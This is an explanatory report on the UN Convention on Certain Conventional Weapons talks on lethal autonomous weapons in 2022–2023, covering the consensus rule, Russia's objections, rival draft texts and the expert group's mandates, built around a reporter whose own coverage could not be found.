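# Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández's reporting on the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2022–2023

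## The reporter, the magazine and the Geneva talks

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should restrict these weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that limits particular kinds of arms. By September 2026, governments had not produced a treaty on LAWS or agreed on a definition.

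Gabriela Iveliz Rosa-Hernández, a specialist in Russian security policy, reported between April 2022 and September 2023 for Arms Control Today, a Washington magazine that follows the talks. Searches under her name found no article by her on the talks, so it is uncertain whether she covered them. Without such an article, there is no fair basis for crediting her with an account or opinion of them.

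### Rosa-Hernández's work

Rosa-Hernández speaks Russian and specialises in the Russian military and the agreements that limit conventional forces in Europe. According to the Arms Control Association's staff profile, *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández*, she was a research associate at the association from April 2022 through September 2023. She did research and analysis, reported for the association's magazine and maintained some of its online reference material. Before that, she was a research fellow in the Eurasia programme of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, and contributed to research on Russian security policy for the US Department of Defense.

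She later moved to CNA, a research organisation in Virginia that does much of its work for the US Navy. In CNA's *Gabriela Rosa Hernandez*, her time at the association appears as work on the erosion of conventional arms control in Europe and on what states signal when they are open about their forces. Her more recent subjects there include Russian strategic deterrence and nuclear arms control. (The spellings vary: the association prints her surname without a hyphen, and CNA drops the accent as well.)

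Two pieces of her writing from the period have firm dates. In August 2022 she was writing twice-weekly updates on the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to an Arms Control Association newsletter. The association also lists an article she published in *Trust & Verify (VERTIC)* in December 2022, on arming Ukraine and the risk that the weapons would end up in the wrong hands. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gabriela Iveliz Rosa Hernández* adds the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and RealClearDefense to the outlets that ran her research. Autonomous weapons appear in none of these three profiles. Her expertise would still have suited the story, since Russia's objections did the most to shape the July 2022 session.

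The magazine's publication dates limit which issues could contain a report by her. The 2022 expert session closed on 29 July, after the summer issue had gone out. The contents list for that issue, which the Arms Control Association (2022) mailed to readers, includes news of a declaration on explosive weapons and a change in US landmine policy, but no news titles on autonomous weapons. The September 2022 issue was therefore the first that could have reported the July session, and it was prepared during the same weeks as the nuclear conference she was covering. The second session of 2023 ended on 19 May, so June was the first issue that could have reported it. The latest entry in the association's list of her recent publications and citations is dated 1 May 2023. This is slight evidence against a June article, though such lists are often incomplete.

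The articles about autonomous weapons that are easy to find are by other writers. Michael Klare, who writes for the magazine on military technology, reported the failure of the December 2021 review conference in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, before Rosa-Hernández had joined. Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director, then wrote *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Kimball, 2022). In April 2023, Klare described the split between states that wanted voluntary codes of conduct and states that wanted binding rules in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023). Rosa-Hernández may still have written an article for the September or December 2022 issue, or for one of the 2023 issues.

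### What a report in Arms Control Today is good for

Arms Control Today (2022) describes itself as a monthly journal on nonproliferation and global security, and it states that the opinions in it belong to the authors alone. That notice matters because its publisher, the Arms Control Association, exists to promote arms control and has lobbied openly on autonomous weapons. The association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* urged every government in the CCW to support the start of formal negotiations. Readers can expect accurate reporting from people who would like the talks to succeed, but that preference may show in whom they quote and in words such as "blocked" and "no progress".

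Kimball's seven-paragraph report of November 2022 is a fair example of the short news format. It covers a joint statement that an Austrian diplomat, Alexander Kmentt, delivered at the UN General Assembly for 70 delegations, including the United States. The report quotes the passage on human control over the use of force, gives a paragraph of background on the CCW, and notes which signatories still backed the Geneva talks. That is a lot for the space, but it leaves no room to explain what the expert group had agreed or failed to agree three months earlier. The report also dates the statement 22 October in its first paragraph and 21 October in its last.

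A news report can add comments from individual diplomats. For a later article, the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, Kmentt told the magazine that the expert discussions had to move to negotiations on a binding treaty as soon as possible, and that other forums, such as the General Assembly, should build momentum for regulation alongside them. The expert group's end-of-session reports leave out such remarks by named diplomats, although other UN records include national statements. A news report can also name the state that objected. This matters a good deal because the group's own reports need everyone's consent, so a delegation can block a description of its conduct that it dislikes.

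When the CCW parties met in November 2023 to settle the group's next mandate (the decision that sets what it may do and for how long), they sent observers out of the room on the last day. *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors these meetings, records that delegations discussed the mandate only behind closed doors, sometimes after hours. Anyone who wrote about the mandate negotiations therefore had to rely on what participants chose to say afterwards. The UN documents are the only reliable source for the agreed wording.

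### How the forum works

The CCW deals with conventional weapons that, in the words of its official title, may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". The main text is a framework that bans nothing itself. The restrictions are in five attached protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. Carnegie Council's *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales* describes this flexibility as an advantage, because the parties could add a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons without reopening the rest of the treaty. The new protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

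The states that have joined the CCW are called its High Contracting Parties. Kimball counted 125 in November 2022, and by March 2026 there were 128. They make its decisions at annual meetings and at a larger Review Conference about every five years.

The parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, which reported to the parties' own meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the 2016 Review Conference, they replaced these with a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. Most of the experts come from the states' own delegations, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban* notes, and they speak for their governments.

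The group is also "open-ended", a UN term that, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, means every party to the CCW may take part. Others can attend without a say in the decisions. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a speech to a wider UN audience, the group's Dutch chair invited UN members outside the treaty to attend as observers or, preferably, to join the treaty. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) shows that an observer state, the European Union, the Red Cross, the UN's own disarmament research institute and several campaign groups attended without a say in the decisions. The group met for ten days that year, five in March and five in July.

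The parties make every decision by consensus, not by vote. In UN practice, consensus means that no state objects. The chair reads out a draft decision and asks whether any delegation objects, and states that stay silent count as having agreed. If the chair proposed that the group begin negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons, and all 125 parties were present, a single objection would block the proposal even if the other 124 accepted it. The chair could then drop the matter or reword the text until the objector relented, which would give that state great influence over the wording. The General Assembly decides by majority, so a proposal there would pass by 124 to 1, although Assembly resolutions do not bind states in the way a treaty does.

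Every stage on the way to a treaty requires consensus. The expert group needs it to adopt its report, the parties need it to authorise negotiations, and the negotiators would need it to adopt the final text. Procedural decisions require it too. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the November 2023 meeting spent a full day offering proposals on how to proceed, Russia accepted none of them, and the delegations had to hold the entire meeting in informal mode. Since a failed decision leaves things as they are, a state that is satisfied with existing law loses little by objecting. A majority, however large, can only put pressure on the states that object. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that 76 states supported a move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half its membership.

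The forum requires consensus mostly because the states with the most to lose would not otherwise come. Klare named Russia and the United States as the main obstacles to binding limits and pointed out that both had large plans for autonomous weapons in their own forces. A treaty that such states helped to write and then joined would restrain far more weapons than one they ignored. That is a serious argument, but it assumes that they will eventually agree to something, which looks less likely after a decade of meetings than it did in 2014. The consensus rule does not prevent all agreement. The expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The group's mandate was to formulate elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature, a wording that both supporters and opponents of a treaty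 could accept.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most participants start from something like Human Rights Watch's description of systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. This description is hard to apply to some weapons. It excludes a drone whose pilot picks out each target from a screen. Read literally, it includes a ship's defensive gun that detects and fires at incoming missiles on its own once the crew switches it to automatic, though few people have that gun in mind when they talk about killer robots. A munition that searches an area, proposes a target and attacks unless an operator cancels within a few seconds is even harder to classify. The operator could have intervened, but the description does not settle whether a person with four seconds and a blurred image exercised control.

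The disagreement persists because the definition would determine much of what the treaty covers. If it included only machines that act without any human supervision, a ban might not affect any weapon that armies own. If it included every system that can fire without a new command, it would cover air defences already in service, and the states that own them would reject it. Kimball noted that several major powers were developing or already fielding autonomous combat vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. Those governments have a direct interest in the definition, and the consensus rule allows each of them to block any version it dislikes.

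So the group has worked around the lack of a definition. Its formal title refers to "emerging technologies in the area of" lethal autonomous weapons systems, which avoids specifying which weapons those are, and delegates tend to discuss the "characterisation" of the weapons, a looser term than "definition". This allows some progress. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the group adopted a report in May 2023 affirming that states must comply with international law throughout the life cycle of weapons based on these technologies. A government can accept that duty without conceding that any of its weapons is a LAWS.

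A prohibition, by contrast, needs a definition, because a state has to know what it is giving up. The UN Secretary-General has called for a global ban, and *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), records that the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights joined that call in 2023. But the Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly the next year, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), set out the definitions and characterisations that states had submitted, without prejudice to their individual positions. In September 2025 delegates in Geneva were still arguing over how to characterise the weapons and, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports, over the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the phrase meant to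 mark the boundary of a prohibition.

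## The July 2022 session and Russia's objections

On 29 July 2022, after a week of negotiation in Geneva, the expert group adopted a report that contained no new government commitments on autonomous weapons. No account of that week by Rosa-Hernández has been found, and the Arms Control Association lists no stories on autonomous weapons for October 2022. The evidence comes from the UN's record, which every delegation had to accept, and from campaigners who followed the talks closely and wanted a treaty.

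### From March to July

The year's first session opened on 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia refused to let the group meet formally. Its delegation complained of being "discriminated against" through the travel restrictions that followed the invasion, according to *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (2022), one of Ray Acheson's daily bulletins on the July talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The complaint had some basis, since most of Europe had just closed its airspace to Russian aircraft, but Russia already had diplomats in Geneva at its permanent mission.

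The United Nations report on the year's work covers the dispute in one sentence, which states that the group met "in an informal format" from 9 to 11 March. The report gives no reason and names no country. Delegates can talk at an informal meeting but cannot adopt anything, and the group did not adopt even its agenda until 25 July, the sixth of its ten days for the year.

The chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, filled the gap with three rounds of online talks between April and June. The second round covered human control, ethics and accountability. Acheson and Pytlak (2022), in *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, saw agreement emerging on many aspects of these subjects, though states still disagreed over whether the rules should be binding or voluntary. The last round covered ways to assess and reduce risk, according to Reaching Critical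 Will's *UN working group on autonomous weapons concludes informal talks* (2022).

Delegations also continued to submit working papers. Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, counted four new ones before the July session, and the UN report lists ten for the year. Eleven states, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, submitted a draft of a sixth CCW protocol. Chile and Mexico set out elements for a legally binding instrument, while the United States and five allies proposed principles and good practices. Russia's paper was titled *Application of International Law to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

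Stop Killer Robots (2022), a campaign coalition, claimed that every proposal except Russia's combined prohibitions with regulations. This probably oversimplifies the proposals. The adopted report lists a non-binding instrument among the options that delegations had put forward, so some of these "prohibitions" may have been political promises. States could agree that nobody should use certain weapons and still disagree about whether to write that into law.

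Damico's programme for the July session set aside Monday for debate and the other four days for the text of the report, so the argument over wording took up most of the week. Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots complained that delegations had spent the opening days on whether the CCW was "an" appropriate forum for the subject or "the" appropriate forum. A state that had accepted "the" would find it harder to justify starting talks elsewhere.

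On the last day Damico met delegations one by one, and the full group did not reconvene until after five in the evening. By then he had to release the interpreters and change rooms. Acheson (2022) reports in *Road to nowhere* that Russia declared the meeting informal and tried to use that to expel the non-governmental organisations. Eleven delegations, including the United States and Pakistan, defended the campaigners' right to be there. Damico let them stay, which is why there is a campaigner's account of how the group adopted its report.

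### What the adopted report left out

Damico had proposed a more ambitious draft. By Acheson's account, the negotiators removed all the details about elements and possible measures for an agreement, the conclusions about what kinds of control are necessary, and the possible processes for achieving that control. Article 36, a British group that campaigns against weapons that harm civilians, calls Damico's points "succinct but valuable" in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022). The adopted text is consistent with Acheson's description, but Acheson summarizes the deleted sentences without quoting them, so it is hard to judge how much the draft would have required of governments.

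The adopted report records that delegations "presented and discussed" proposals for measures, and it lists the options in one paragraph. They range from legally binding instruments under the CCW, through a non-binding instrument and greater clarity about existing duties, to the option that "no further legal measures are needed". The group endorsed none of them, and the paragraph does not show how many states supported each.

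The conclusions contain nothing on human control. The closest they come is a sentence stating that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with international humanitarian law, next to a reminder that states are responsible for their wrongful acts. Both points were already true before the meeting, and they establish who must obey the law but not how much control a person needs over a weapon to be able to obey it. The conclusions that Acheson saw disappear were about that question.

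The parties had instructed the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group reported only that it had "considered proposals and discussed the elaboration" of such measures, which suggests that it had not elaborated any.

The mandate the group recommended for the following year repeats the old task but asks the group to "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Acheson also wrote that the group had simply rolled over its mandate, which is nearly right. Russia wanted to limit the 2023 session to ten days, but the group left its length for the parties to settle in November.

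It is less clear who objected to what, because the UN report does not attribute positions to individual states. Article 36 wrote that Russia "effectively vetoed any progress". Acheson blamed "a tiny handful of states" for the deletions without naming them. SIPRI's account of the 2022 talks cites Acheson's bulletin and an interview with a Chilean diplomat, so it is only partly independent. There is good evidence that Russia led the resistance, but it does not establish that Russia objected to each deleted passage, or that everyone else would have accepted the draft if Russia had not objected.

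### Russia's case

Russia's legal argument was that existing law is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 1* summarises it in hostile terms as the claim that humanitarian law can regulate these weapons and states just need to implement it. The title of Russia's working paper also suggests this position.

The argument is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Humanitarian law already applies to new weapons. It requires commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians, so a commander who sends a machine into a village breaches that duty if the machine cannot tell them apart. On this view, a new treaty would either repeat the duty or forbid weapons that an army could use lawfully.

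Reaching Critical Will replied by pointing to Ukraine, where Russia was showing how little the rules of war restrained it. Its bulletin also mentions American bombing in Iraq and Afghanistan and Israeli bombing in Gaza. The point about Ukraine is hard to answer as a comment on Russia's sincerity, but it is a weaker argument for a treaty, since a government that ignores the present rules might ignore new ones too.

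A better reply concerns responsibility. Humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and the group's later chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told Reuters in 2026 that some states want new rules to close the gaps this may leave. If a weapon picks a target nobody foresaw and kills a family, the state remains responsible for any breach of the law, as the 2022 report affirms, but a prosecutor may struggle to find a person who intended the attack or should have expected it. Implementing the existing rules better would not obviously help, because everyone involved may have followed them.

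Russia also promoted the benefits of autonomous weapons on 26 July, as did the United States. In *Weapons don't save lives*, Acheson (2022) accused both of treating the CCW as an arms fair. The weapons do have military advantages, and the Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists speed, efficiency and fewer casualties among soldiers. Supporters often add the humanitarian claim that a machine may hit fewer civilians by mistake because it does not tire or panic.

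If that is true of some weapons, it is a good reason not to ban all of them, but not a reason to reject a rule on human control or a ban limited to weapons that cannot comply with the law. The United States evidently saw no contradiction, since it argued for the benefits in July and in October joined the statement on human control that Kimball reported.

### Whether the consensus rule was to blame

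Campaigners blamed the forum. After the Review Conference of December 2021, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) argued that consensus had allowed a few states with heavy investments in military AI to prevent agreement on regulation. By November 2022, Human Rights Watch (2022) still blamed consensus, but also the parties' lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. It wanted governments to negotiate elsewhere. Article 36 agreed, and thought the July failure made Norway, the Netherlands and Germany look "increasingly desperate" in defending the CCW as the only appropriate forum.

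The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, adds that 66 UN members are outside the CCW. It also objects that the forum largely ignores human rights and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. (The guide is out of date in describing the CCW as limited to war between states. In 2001 the parties extended the treaty to civil wars, for those that accept the amendment.)

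Defenders of the CCW answer that a treaty needs the main military powers. Governments have gone outside the CCW before, to ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and Russia, China and the United States joined neither treaty. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine. The United States announced in June 2022 that it would follow the main terms of the mine treaty outside the Korean peninsula, but in late 2024 it agreed to send mines to Ukraine. So the mine ban had some influence on a government that never joined, until a war made mines look useful, as autonomous weapons already do.

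If the 73 parties taking part in July 2022 had voted, Damico's draft would probably have passed, since Acheson reports that most delegations supported the outcome it pointed towards. The report would have contained conclusions on human control, and a recorded vote would have shown who opposed them. The consensus rule therefore explains why the report lacked these conclusions, but it does not explain the lack of a treaty that restrains Russia, because no voting rule can make a state join a treaty.

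The group's later work also suggests that the rule alone did not cause the 2022 failure. Its consensus report of September 2026 includes a characterisation of LAWS and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to Human Rights Watch, the report also affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment, which the 2022 conclusions left out. Russia and the United States weakened the text but did not block it. The rule was the same in both years, so something else must account for the difference. The war in Ukraine does not fully explain the 2022 failure either, because the Review Conference had failed in much the same way two months before the invasion.

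The disagreement over binding law has hardly changed. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States, among others, still opposed new legally binding instruments, arguing that existing laws suffice. This makes the disagreement a bigger obstacle to a treaty than the consensus rule. It also suggests that Russia's objections in 2022 may have spared other governments the embarrassment of objecting themselves. In a forum that votes, those governments could no longer rely on Russia to block a treaty for them. Such a forum could produce a treaty sooner, though mainly for the states that already want one.

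The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and took part in the talks, has supported using both routes. After the July session, its *Autonomous weapons* (2022) called for immediate steps towards binding rules. Four years later, the ICRC asked states to affirm the urgency of negotiations in a General Assembly resolution and to start negotiating a new protocol at the CCW's November 2026 Review Conference.

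## The 2023 sessions and the rival proposals

No article by Rosa-Hernández on the 2023 sessions has turned up. Klare's "Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons" is the magazine's account of the March session. It came out in April 2023, and the Arms Control Association lists three publications or citations of hers dated 1 April 2023, so she may have written for the same issue on another subject.

The expert group met on 6–10 March and 15–19 May, again chaired by Damico. According to Klare, the United States, the United Kingdom and many of their allies wanted voluntary rules. Austria, most Latin American countries and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing states, wanted binding ones. Both camps had proposals before the group in March.

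Klare is less reliable on the origins of the American-led text. He says it draws heavily on a declaration that Washington issued in February 2023, and he leaves South Korea off the list of sponsors. But the same six governments had submitted a paper of principles and good practices in March 2022, according to *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a comparison by Anand and Puscas (2023) for the UN's disarmament research institute. The American-led text and the declaration share ideas, but the six governments had begun this effort in Geneva almost a year before the declaration.

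### The draft articles

The voluntary camp's text was *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which the United States submitted together with the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia. Its definition, based on the verbs "identify, select, and engage", is close to the ordinary meaning of LAWS, though the six governments adopted it only for their draft.

Article 1 prohibits designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would always cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. Developers must also make the weapon's effects predictable and controllable enough for a commander to obey the law. The suggested measures are testing, legal reviews, self-destruct mechanisms, limits on the types of target and on how long and how widely the weapon operates, and steps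 to reduce "automation bias", the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily.

Under Article 2, soldiers may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function should perform, what the customary alternatives are, and how urgent the situation is. The urgency factor gives commanders wide latitude, since those under fire can nearly always claim it.

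Articles 3 to 5 apply the main duties of humanitarian law: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires that commanders intend to strike military objectives and that the weapon be reliable enough to direct force at them. Proportionality prohibits commanders from ordering an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires them to work out which precautions are feasible. These may include changing the time or place of the attack, warning civilians, or monitoring the weapon. Under Article 6, on accountability, states should train their personnel, keep the weapons within a responsible chain of command, give operators controls they can understand, and investigate incidents.

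Article 7 provides that the earlier articles create no legal obligations. Those articles use the word "must" throughout, but a state that ignored them would be in breach only if it also broke a rule that already bound it. The use of "prohibitions" in the draft's title is therefore a little misleading.

### The treaty proposals

The states that wanted a binding instrument did not share a single text. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), submitted by Argentina and ten other states and resubmitted in 2023, came closest to a finished treaty. Its seven articles cover general provisions, characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations, weapons reviews, risk mitigation, compliance, and consultations. The American-led draft covers most of the same subjects, so the headings alone show little of the disagreement between the two.

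As Anand and Puscas summarise the protocol's last two articles, Article 6 deals with violations by people, or on territory, under a member state's jurisdiction or control, and with disputes about what the protocol means. Article 7 requires an annual conference and an annual report from each member on its compliance. The six governments, by contrast, would leave each state to investigate its own forces without requiring it to report to anyone. An annual report is weak supervision, since a government can write whatever it likes, but other governments could at least question it.

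Austria's paper for the March session was more specific about what a treaty should ban. Klare quotes its objection to weapons that choose people as targets in a way that violates "the dignity and worth of the human person". The paper would also prohibit systems that were not under effective human control at all times. Moyes and Sohrabi (2023), in *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere*, list the State of Palestine, Pakistan and Russia as the other states that submitted new individual papers. As their title suggests, they expected the ideas to be most useful in another forum.

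### A munition that hunts radars

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an enemy's mobile air-defence radars. It knows they are somewhere in a valley, but their crews switch them on only for short periods. So it launches a munition that circles for two hours, searches for the right kind of signal and dives on the transmitter. Israel's Harpy, which is not a new weapon, works in roughly this way.

Under the American-led draft, the air force could probably use the munition. Its engineers have restricted the munition to certain signals, one valley and two hours. Article 3 lets a commander aim at "potential" targets, so nobody needs to know in advance which radar the munition will hit, as long as it can reliably tell an air-defence radar from one at an airport. The commander must also estimate the danger to civilians in the valley during those two hours. If a radar truck then parks beside a school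 and switches on, the munition may still attack it. The commander would not necessarily have broken any rule, because the estimate was reasonable at launch and monitoring is only one of the precautions to consider.

Austria's requirement of effective control at all times could lead to a different result. If the operators lose contact with the munition after launch, nobody can stop it when the truck reaches the school, so on a strict reading the weapon would be illegal. On a looser reading, the limits on signals, area and time would count as a form of control, and the weapon might be legal. The treaty's supporters would have to choose between these readings, and the choice would matter a great deal to governments that already own such weapons. A ban on targeting people would not protect the truck's crew, because the munition is aimed at a transmitter, even though it would very likely kill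 the people next to it.

In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as an air-defence radar. The American-led draft uses the wider definition in existing law, under which an object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. If an army took over a civilian harbour radar to track aircraft, a commander could target it with an autonomous munition under the American-led draft but not under the ICRC's rule. A good practical argument for the narrower rule is that the radar transmits the same signal whoever operates it, so the munition could not detect that the army had left and the harbour staff had returned.

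### Why the United States opposed a treaty

In October 2022 the United States joined the General Assembly statement that Kimball reported, and seemed to be moving towards the treaty camp. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* counted it among the 70 countries that had come to favour limits. But limits can take the form of policy, principle or law, so Washington could endorse the statement's language on human control without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

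The US made its preference clearer in February 2023, when Bonnie Jenkins, its under secretary of state for arms control, presented a declaration at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in The Hague. The declaration drew on the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomy in weapons and urged governments to adopt good practices in design, testing and use, including steps to "minimize unintended bias". Participation was voluntary, and only each country's own laws would apply to these efforts.

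The United States made two main arguments. The first was that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, so the expert group should produce guidance on how to obey it. Most CCW parties at the group's session in autumn 2021 had asked for a new binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), but the United States, Russia and India were among those that thought existing law sufficient. The second argument was that the weapons might spare civilians. Jenkins argued that AI would make force more accurate and so help armies respect the law, and Article 5 of the draft suggests that commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution.

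The United States was willing to write down more than Russia was. The draft articles contain far more detail than anything the group had agreed in 2022, and an army that followed them carefully would probably kill fewer civilians by mistake. Guidance of this kind may be more useful than a short treaty to a government that already intends to obey the law, but a less careful government loses nothing by ignoring it.

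Critics also say that general rules leave out the hardest cases. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) made this criticism of a later draft, saying that its prohibitions largely repeated existing law. The statement called for explicit bans on systems that target people and on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity among its reasons.

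Better engineering might correct a machine that misidentifies some groups of people more often than others, and the American approach allows for such fixes. But the objection from dignity is to letting a machine decide to kill a person at all, so it would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. Humanitarian law has no clear rule against leaving that decision to a machine. Meeting the objection therefore requires a new rule, which may not be necessary for someone who cares only about the number of civilian deaths.

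The United States kept its position after the administration that developed it left office. Poland had joined the sponsors of the draft articles by May 2023, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) shows that the United States submitted them again two years later, with Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as additional sponsors. Most of the new sponsors border Russia. In 2026 the United States and Russia still opposed a binding instrument, and the September report that they let the group adopt did not require them to accept one.

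### The May 2023 report

Damico circulated a draft report before the May session. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* says the draft fell short of legal rules but was useful, with a characterisation of the weapons, prohibitions centred on human control, and requirements for regulation. Fifty-two states supported the draft in a joint statement. Others called it a minimum and wanted more.

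It failed despite this support. On the last day, the meeting expelled the observer states, international organisations and campaigners at Russia's insistence, according to Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). Russia had tried and failed to remove the campaigners in July 2022. Stop Killer Robots adds that the ICRC could not comment on the report either, and blames the final content on Russia and other states that were investing in the technology.

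The delegations finished in the early hours of Saturday 20 May. Acheson (2023) concluded in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* that states were "no closer to prohibiting or restricting" the weapons. Because the campaigners were not present for the closing negotiations, their accounts are better evidence of what the report lacked than of which delegation removed it.

The main conclusion, according to Article 36, is that states must not use weapons based on these technologies if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". Article 36 calls this circular, since a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use. The conclusion was not new either. The American-led draft reprints a nearly identical conclusion from the expert group's 2019 report, but that version also names weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that are inherently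 indiscriminate.

The conclusion also covers very few weapons. A munition that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer would endanger civilians if released over a village, but an army might use it lawfully against a ship far out at sea, so it is not "incapable" of lawful use. The radar-hunting munition is even more clearly capable of lawful use. To restrict such weapons, a rule has to specify where, when or against what an army may use them, or how much control a person must keep.

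The ICRC agreed with Article 36 that the text was too vague, but was more hopeful about it. In its statement after the session, the ICRC said the report contained "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations" that could form the basis for new international rules, though it wanted more specific and practical regulation. It later drew attention to another passage, in which the group confirmed that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". The word "human" does not appear before "control" in the ICRC's quotation, and the passage does not specify how much control is enough. Still, the passage is not circular, and the July 2022 conclusions contained nothing like it.

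Later drafting supports the ICRC's view more than Article 36's, at least on whether the text could lead to further progress. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, characterises the weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The American-led articles of 2023 used the same three verbs, as had the group in 2019. By August 2026 the ICRC (2026) considered the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. But the criticism of 2023 persisted. In January 2026, more than two and a half years after the group adopted its circular sentence, Human Rights Watch complained that the prohibitions largely repeated existing law.

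## The group's mandates and the push for a treaty, 2021 to 2026

Rosa-Hernández was working for Arms Control Today when the CCW parties met in November 2022 to renew the expert group's mandate, but no report by her on that meeting or any of the mandates has been found. She had left by November 2023, when the parties agreed on the mandate that changed the group's work the most.

The wording of a mandate matters because a delegation can argue that the group has no authority to discuss proposals outside it.

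### Consider, intensify, formulate

The group was originally asked to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. In December 2021, the Review Conference gave it the slightly firmer task of considering proposals and elaborating possible measures, which could mean anything from a good-practice document to a treaty.

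Klare reported for the Arms Control Association that experts saw no mandate from that conference for substantive work on a binding measure. This slightly overstates the restriction, because the parties also told the group to take the CCW's existing protocols into account as an example, and all five are binding. Argentina and ten other states could therefore submit a complete draft protocol without exceeding the mandate. But the other delegations only had to consider it, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico said openly at the end of the conference that they might look for another route to a treaty.

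The parties had three days in November 2022 for all the CCW's business. According to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*, a handful of states spent the short time set aside for the expert group's report on largely irrelevant amendments, and campaigners had to leave the meeting. The parties then agreed that the group would intensify its work in 2023, as Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2023* records. Delegates were to consider proposals more intensively, but what they could produce did not change.

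In November 2023, the parties gave the group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group now had to write a single set of elements, which might include a characterisation of the weapons, a prohibition or a rule on testing, and could no longer finish by listing what everyone had suggested. The parties added "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty or a code of conduct. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later read the sentence aloud to diplomats and called it a "carefully crafted formula", according to the Government of the Netherlands. The mandate ran for three years, to the end of 2026, so its supporters did not have to argue for renewal every year.

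None of these decisions contained the verb "negotiate", which the CCW parties had used before. In December 2002 they told an earlier expert group to negotiate an instrument on explosive remnants of war, and within a year they had adopted the treaty's fifth protocol. The 2002 mandate did not require the instrument to be binding either, so the instruction to negotiate may have mattered more than the kind of instrument named. Delegates who negotiate are bargaining over a text that they expect their governments to adopt, while those who formulate elements can accept a sentence and still maintain a year later that it should never become law.

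### Ten days a year

The parties also decide how long the group may meet. For 2023, states that wanted faster progress asked for twenty days, Russia wanted ten, and the group got ten again.

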